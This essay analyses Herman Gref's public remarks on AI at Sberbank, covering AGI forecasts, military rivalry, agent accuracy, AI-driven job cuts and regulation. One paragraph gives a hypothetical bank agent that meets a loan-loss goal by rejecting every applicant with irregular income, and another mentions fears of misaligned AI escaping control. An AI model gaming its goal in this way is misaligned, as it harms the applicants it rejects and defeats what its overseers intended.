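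These results refute the idea that a model trained on human knowledge can only rearrange it. However, people posed the problems, and mathematics suits AI unusually well because software can check many answers. A developer can let a model try a problem thousands of times and reward the attempts that pass, so the model learns from its own work as well as from human text. Nobody can check a ten-year business strategy that way. Gref could reasonably make the narrower argument that models still depend heavily on human data and judgement wherever a right answer is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm.

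### Faster progress, and Hassabis's forecast

Five weeks after calling AI a baby, Gref told AI Journey that 2026 had brought progress not seen in at least the previous three years, and that the pace of progress had increased by a factor of two to three. РИА Новости's *Греф отметил прогресс в развитии ИИ в 2026 году* (2026) quotes him as relying on "general estimates". He did not say whose they were or what they measured. Test scores, the length of tasks agents can finish and the price of a given level of ability would each give a different figure.

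The two remarks do not contradict each other, since babies grow quickly. ПРАЙМ reported that in the October speech, too, he named the pace of AI among the biggest "challenges" and a cause for alarm. The acceleration is harder to reconcile with the limit. If reliance on human text were already holding models back, one would expect progress to slow, but Gref says that it has doubled or tripled. The limit could still lie further ahead, but then it would be of little help in predicting the next few years.

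He might answer that AI is gaining other sources of training data. He told AI Journey that the most important change of 2026 was AI's move from virtual space into the real world. A robot can learn from cameras and sensors as well as from text. Sber is also relying on this. According to Karpenko, the technological leap that Gref has promised for 2027 draws partly on "physical AI", meaning systems that act in the physical world through robots.

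Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was more definite that autumn. *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reported in October that he expected AGI within two to three years, or by late 2029 at the latest. On dates alone Gref sounds more optimistic, since "the next models" could arrive well before then. But Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is much harder to achieve than a declaration.

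Hassabis has also proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This test is directly relevant to Gref's argument because a model that passed would have gone far beyond the accumulated knowledge of its time, and would have done so in physics, where a proof checker is little help. Gref has not given a test of this kind for his own forecast, so if a developer declares its next model to be AGI, there will be no way to tell whether the model meets his standard.

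## What Gref has said about risk, jobs and regulation

Gref usually talks about AI as something people will direct, however capable it becomes. On 23 October 2026, at the conference where he called AI "a baby", he said he had once been less sure of this.

### Losing control

Gref said that about two years earlier he had understood where AI was heading but not which human functions it would master. ПРАЙМ quoted him as asking where the limit was and "what will be left for us, people". He was worried because the tool that people had invented was starting to become a subject, meaning something that acts on its own account.

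He then said that "we" had come out of this state and that such worries had somehow left everyone. But he added that they had not necessarily disappeared, and that new ones had come. In the remarks ПРАЙМ published, the only new worry he named was the pace of AI, and he did not explain why the old one had faded. AI has become much more capable since 2024, as he often points out, so his original reason for concern is stronger now.

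Gref may have found an answer in a division of labour between people and AI. In September he told Lenta.ru that AI could eventually take over all logic that follows an algorithm, but that people would always decide what to do and why. This would leave people a role, but it doesn't guarantee that they will stay in control. For example, a bank might give an AI agent the goal of reducing loan losses, and the agent could meet it by rejecting every applicant with an irregular income, which nobody at the bank wanted.

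AI researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. Some fear that a very capable misaligned system could escape human control and even cause human extinction. Gref's worry about a tool becoming a subject is close to this problem, but he was asking what people would still be needed for and didn't discuss whether they would survive. He may have discussed misalignment or extinction elsewhere.

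If the crisis came in late 2024, it had little visible effect on what he did. Sber's planned AI spending for 2026 is more than three times what it spent in 2024. ПРАЙМ reported that at the investor day in November 2026 he said he expected Sber to be "fully autonomous" by the end of 2029, though he called this managed autonomy.

He did not explain who would do the managing. A bank that automates nearly all its decisions cannot have people review each one. Managers can still set limits, check samples and switch a system off, but these methods only work if somebody notices a problem.

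### Military rivalry

At Sber's SPIEF breakfast on 5 June 2026, Gref warned of a "huge risk" that someone would try to use AI to gain a critical lead in military technology, and said that this must not happen under any circumstances. He compared the present to the time of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. TASS (2026) left the comparison out of its list of his key statements from the breakfast. The wording here comes from *Herman Gref on AI military applications*, CEOInterviews' transcript of a video of the event. CEOInterviews is a site that collects executives' remarks, and readers can check its transcript against the recording.

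His warning could support two different policies. If nobody should have a decisive lead, the leading countries could agree to limit military AI, or the countries that are behind could try to catch up, as the Soviet Union did when it tested an atomic bomb in 1949. The rest of Gref's speech points towards catching up. He told the audience that Russia was "definitely among the five countries that belong to this club" of AI developers and that the gap with the others would narrow. A country that is behind also has little to lose by objecting to someone else's lead.

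Vedyakhin had used the nuclear comparison seven months earlier. "A new 'nuclear club' is emerging globally," he told Bryanski in *New AI club will bestow nuclear-like power on the winners*. He said a country belongs to it only if it has its own national language model, and he counted seven members, two more than Gref. He wanted Russia to have at least two or three original models, rather than retrained foreign ones, for public services, healthcare and education. His main practical argument was that nobody should upload confidential data to a foreign model.

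That argument is sound without the nuclear comparison, which is misleading about deterrence. A country with a few dozen warheads can deter a country with thousands, because even a few would do unbearable damage, but a language model gives its owner no such protection. If AI does decide military strength, a country whose models are six months behind may be weaker. Vedyakhin himself expected the gap in computing power to grow.

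The Russian state wants home-grown models for defence. In April 2026 Putin held a Kremlin meeting on linking AI to national defence, according to www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI*. He demanded that developers build and train basic models entirely in Russia. A new headquarters under Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister, and Maxim Oreshkin of the presidential administration is to coordinate the work.

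Sber and Yandex lead Russia's effort to build such models, so Sber is an obvious candidate to supply them to the army. That does not show the army uses GigaChat, but the state owns a majority of Sber and would be in a strong position to insist that Sber supply them, whatever Gref thinks of an arms race.

### What AI can be trusted with

At GigaConf in September 2026, Gref questioned how far anyone could trust agents with complex tasks and said that their accuracy a year earlier had been 55% at best, according to ПРАЙМ. He also said that large models had overtaken the best experts in finance but still needed work before Sber could depend on them as it does on conventional systems built up over decades.

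Those two statements are more compatible than they may seem. A model that is right 95% of the time is better than a good analyst who is right 90% of the time. But a payment system with the same error rate as that model would send one transfer in twenty to the wrong account, which would make it useless. Banks hold software to a much higher standard than they hold people, and a model that replaces software has to meet that standard.

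Gref sounded far more confident at the investor day seven weeks later. He said AI made decisions in a "significantly more rational" way than people, with greater accuracy and smaller losses. He was talking mainly about lending, where Sber has used models for years and eventually finds out whether each borrower repaid. His doubts in September concerned agents working through long tasks, where mistakes can build up, so he could reasonably hold both views.

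Gref said AI is rational because it is independent. This is partly right, since a credit model cannot take a bribe or favour a relative. But it learns from Sber's past lending, and people choose the data and decide how much risk to accept. If loan officers used to refuse most applicants from a certain town, the bank has few records of how people there repay loans, and a model trained on those records may keep refusing them. Three weeks earlier, Gref had said that AI learns only from the data people have given it, which is a good reason to doubt that its decisions are independent of people.

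In 2019 he reportedly also spoke of losses caused by AI errors. Automation can make a small error expensive. A loan officer might misprice one loan by 1,000 roubles, but a model that makes the same mistake on 100,000 loans costs the bank 100 million. The lower average losses that Gref often cites can therefore come with a greater risk of a single very large loss.

He has been less consistent about which tasks he reserves for people. In September they included creativity, although he had accepted in 2024 that AI could already create new things. In November they included rethinking the business model, innovation, studying customers and inventing "fundamentally new" offers for them, ПРАЙМ reported. He has given no test for deciding when a task should move between people and AI.

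### Jobs

Gref has predicted for a decade that AI will eliminate jobs at Sberbank. In 2016 he forecast that AI would make 80% of the bank's decisions within about five years and that "tens of thousands of people" would lose their jobs, The Moscow Times reported. He said that computers already made about half of the decisions that people had made five years earlier. In May 2017 he said the bank would reduce its worldwide workforce from 325,000 to 280,000 by 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Sberbank, Russia’s largest bank, plans to cut 45,000 jobs by 2025* (2017). A large employer can achieve a cut of that size, about 14% over eight years, partly by not replacing people who leave.

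By September 2023 Gref was presenting AI as a remedy for Russia's shortage of workers. www1.ru quoted him as expecting "very big changes in the labor market" within two to three years. That period has passed. In June 2026, according to TASS, Gref said that unemployment was still at historic lows and that productivity was growing too slowly. AI may have affected particular occupations, but it has not put large numbers of Russians out of work.

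In November 2025, on stage with Putin, Gref said that Sber would lay off 20% of its employees by the end of the year after using AI to detect "inefficient" workers, The Moscow Times reported. In February 2026 he told a congress on public administration that the cut had happened. "We reduced living people," he said, calling it a shock inside the company. Sber had paused the cuts but "in principle" needed to continue them, according to www1.ru (2026).

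It is not clear whom the 20% covers. In February Gref spoke of 20% of staff and then, in the same sentence, of 20% of engineers, while www1.ru described the November plan as cutting a fifth of the central office. Vesti reported that Gref said in September 2026 that about 200,000 people worked in Sberbank's network. If that were the whole workforce after a cut of one fifth, the bank would have cut about 50,000 people in a year. A cut limited to engineers or the central office would be far smaller.

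Comparing the 200,000 with the 325,000 of 2017 also doesn't show how AI has affected staffing. The earlier number covered employees worldwide, before Sberbank left the European market, while the "network" in the later one may mean only part of the bank. A fair comparison would need yearly staff numbers for the same businesses, with departures divided into dismissals, retirements and sales of subsidiaries.

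Even an accurate total for job cuts would not show what role AI played in them. AI can replace the work that people did, or it can help managers choose whom to dismiss. Gref's account in November 2025 mostly described the second use. www1.ru reported that Sber was closing ineffective projects and that a system of several AI agents identified employees whose work it classed as useless. An employer could use such a system to cut staff for purely financial reasons.

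Sber's technology businesses had made cuts shortly before for reasons unrelated to AI. Meduza (2025), citing Russian media and a trade union, reported that four companies belonging to Sber's e-commerce technology arm, Ecom.tech, were laying off IT staff in January 2025. A manager at Kuper, one of the four, expected about 1,600 of Ecom.tech's 8,000 IT workers to lose their jobs. The managers said the cuts were meant to reduce costs and show a profit.

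Gref's later comments about the accuracy of AI agents also cast doubt on using them to judge staff. He said the best agent systems were right 55% of the time in about September 2025, two months before he described agents selecting people for dismissal. The 55% may refer to harder tasks, and managers may have checked every name. But Sber has not said how often the system was wrong or whether employees could challenge its verdict, even though a mistake would harm the employee far more than the bank.

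Gref seems to take the displacement of workers seriously. In September 2026 he said that he spent a lot of time thinking up new businesses to employ people "freed up" from banking, according to РИА Новости. He added that he was not very worried about his own job. But six weeks later he presented a strategy under which Sber will drop most businesses that stay unprofitable, and these may include some that could have employed former bank staff.

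He also told investors that the role of skilled people would grow, while AI gradually took over writing code and developing products. Sber had just cut its number of engineers, who are skilled people, by a fifth. His two claims are consistent only if he means fewer people will each do more important work. The same day, according to Lenta.ru, he said Sber's main goal was a "human-centred" organisation, which only AI could make fully possible. Such a company may well give customers more personal service, but it does not promise employees a job.

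The best argument for the cuts is Gref's point about productivity across the economy, which he summed up as working "smarter" instead of more, according to Vesti. When almost everyone has a job, a company that needs fewer programmers frees them for employers who cannot find any. This works well for programmers but less well for a cashier in a small town where the bank was one of the few offices. Gref's new businesses would have to reach people like that cashier to make much difference.

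### Regulation

Gref's remarks about when to use AI suggest that he favours light regulation. At GigaConf he said that each company should decide for itself how far to trust AI, after weighing its own risks. Lenta.ru reported that he also warned companies that month not to wait until the technology became cheaper and more reliable, because they might lose their place to competitors. Both remarks were advice to businesses, and he may have set out his views on AI law more fully elsewhere.

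There is a good case for leaving the choice to companies. The risk depends on the use, and a bank knows its own processes better than a legislator does. By Gref's account, a rule written for the agents of 2025, with their 55% accuracy, would already be out of date. Russia is behind the United States and China in AI, and strict rules could widen the gap. Central banks already regulate banks, including those that use AI.

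But a company that weighs its own risks will tend to focus on its own losses. If a model wrongly refuses a loan, Sber loses a little interest, while the applicant may lose a home or a business. An employee whom an agent wrongly marks as useless also stands to lose more than Sber does. Rules on explanation and appeal exist to protect these people, and they would apply to Sber more than to almost any other company in Russia.

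Gref therefore has a direct interest in how strict such rules are. He also has unusual influence over them, since Sberbank led the drafting of the national AI strategy and the AI Alliance lobbied for regulatory sandboxes. His argument may still be right, but his assurance about the risks should count for less than evidence from someone without a stake, such as an outside audit of Sber's refusals and dismissals.

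Members of the AI Alliance signed its voluntary code of ethics in October 2021. Under the code, companies should put human interests first, and people, never the AI system, are responsible for the consequences of using it. Gref has likewise said that people will answer for results. A voluntary code can be useful to companies that want to behave well and need a common standard, but it gives a borrower who is refused a loan no right to an explanation, and there is no fine for breaking it.

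Gref's warning about competitors also supports binding rules more strongly than he may intend. If companies adopt AI before it is reliable because they fear that rivals will do so first, a company that waits on its own risks losing business. A minimum standard for everyone would remove that pressure, since no company would lose business by meeting it.

The same reasoning applies to a pause in development. A company or country that stopped by itself would fall behind. This is a strong objection to pausing alone, but a much weaker one to a pause that all the leading developers join and can verify. Gref's SPIEF warning about a critical military lead would even be a reason to want such a pause, because it would keep any country from pulling further ahead. Sber would also have to accept a limit on the technology Gref has put at the centre of its strategy.
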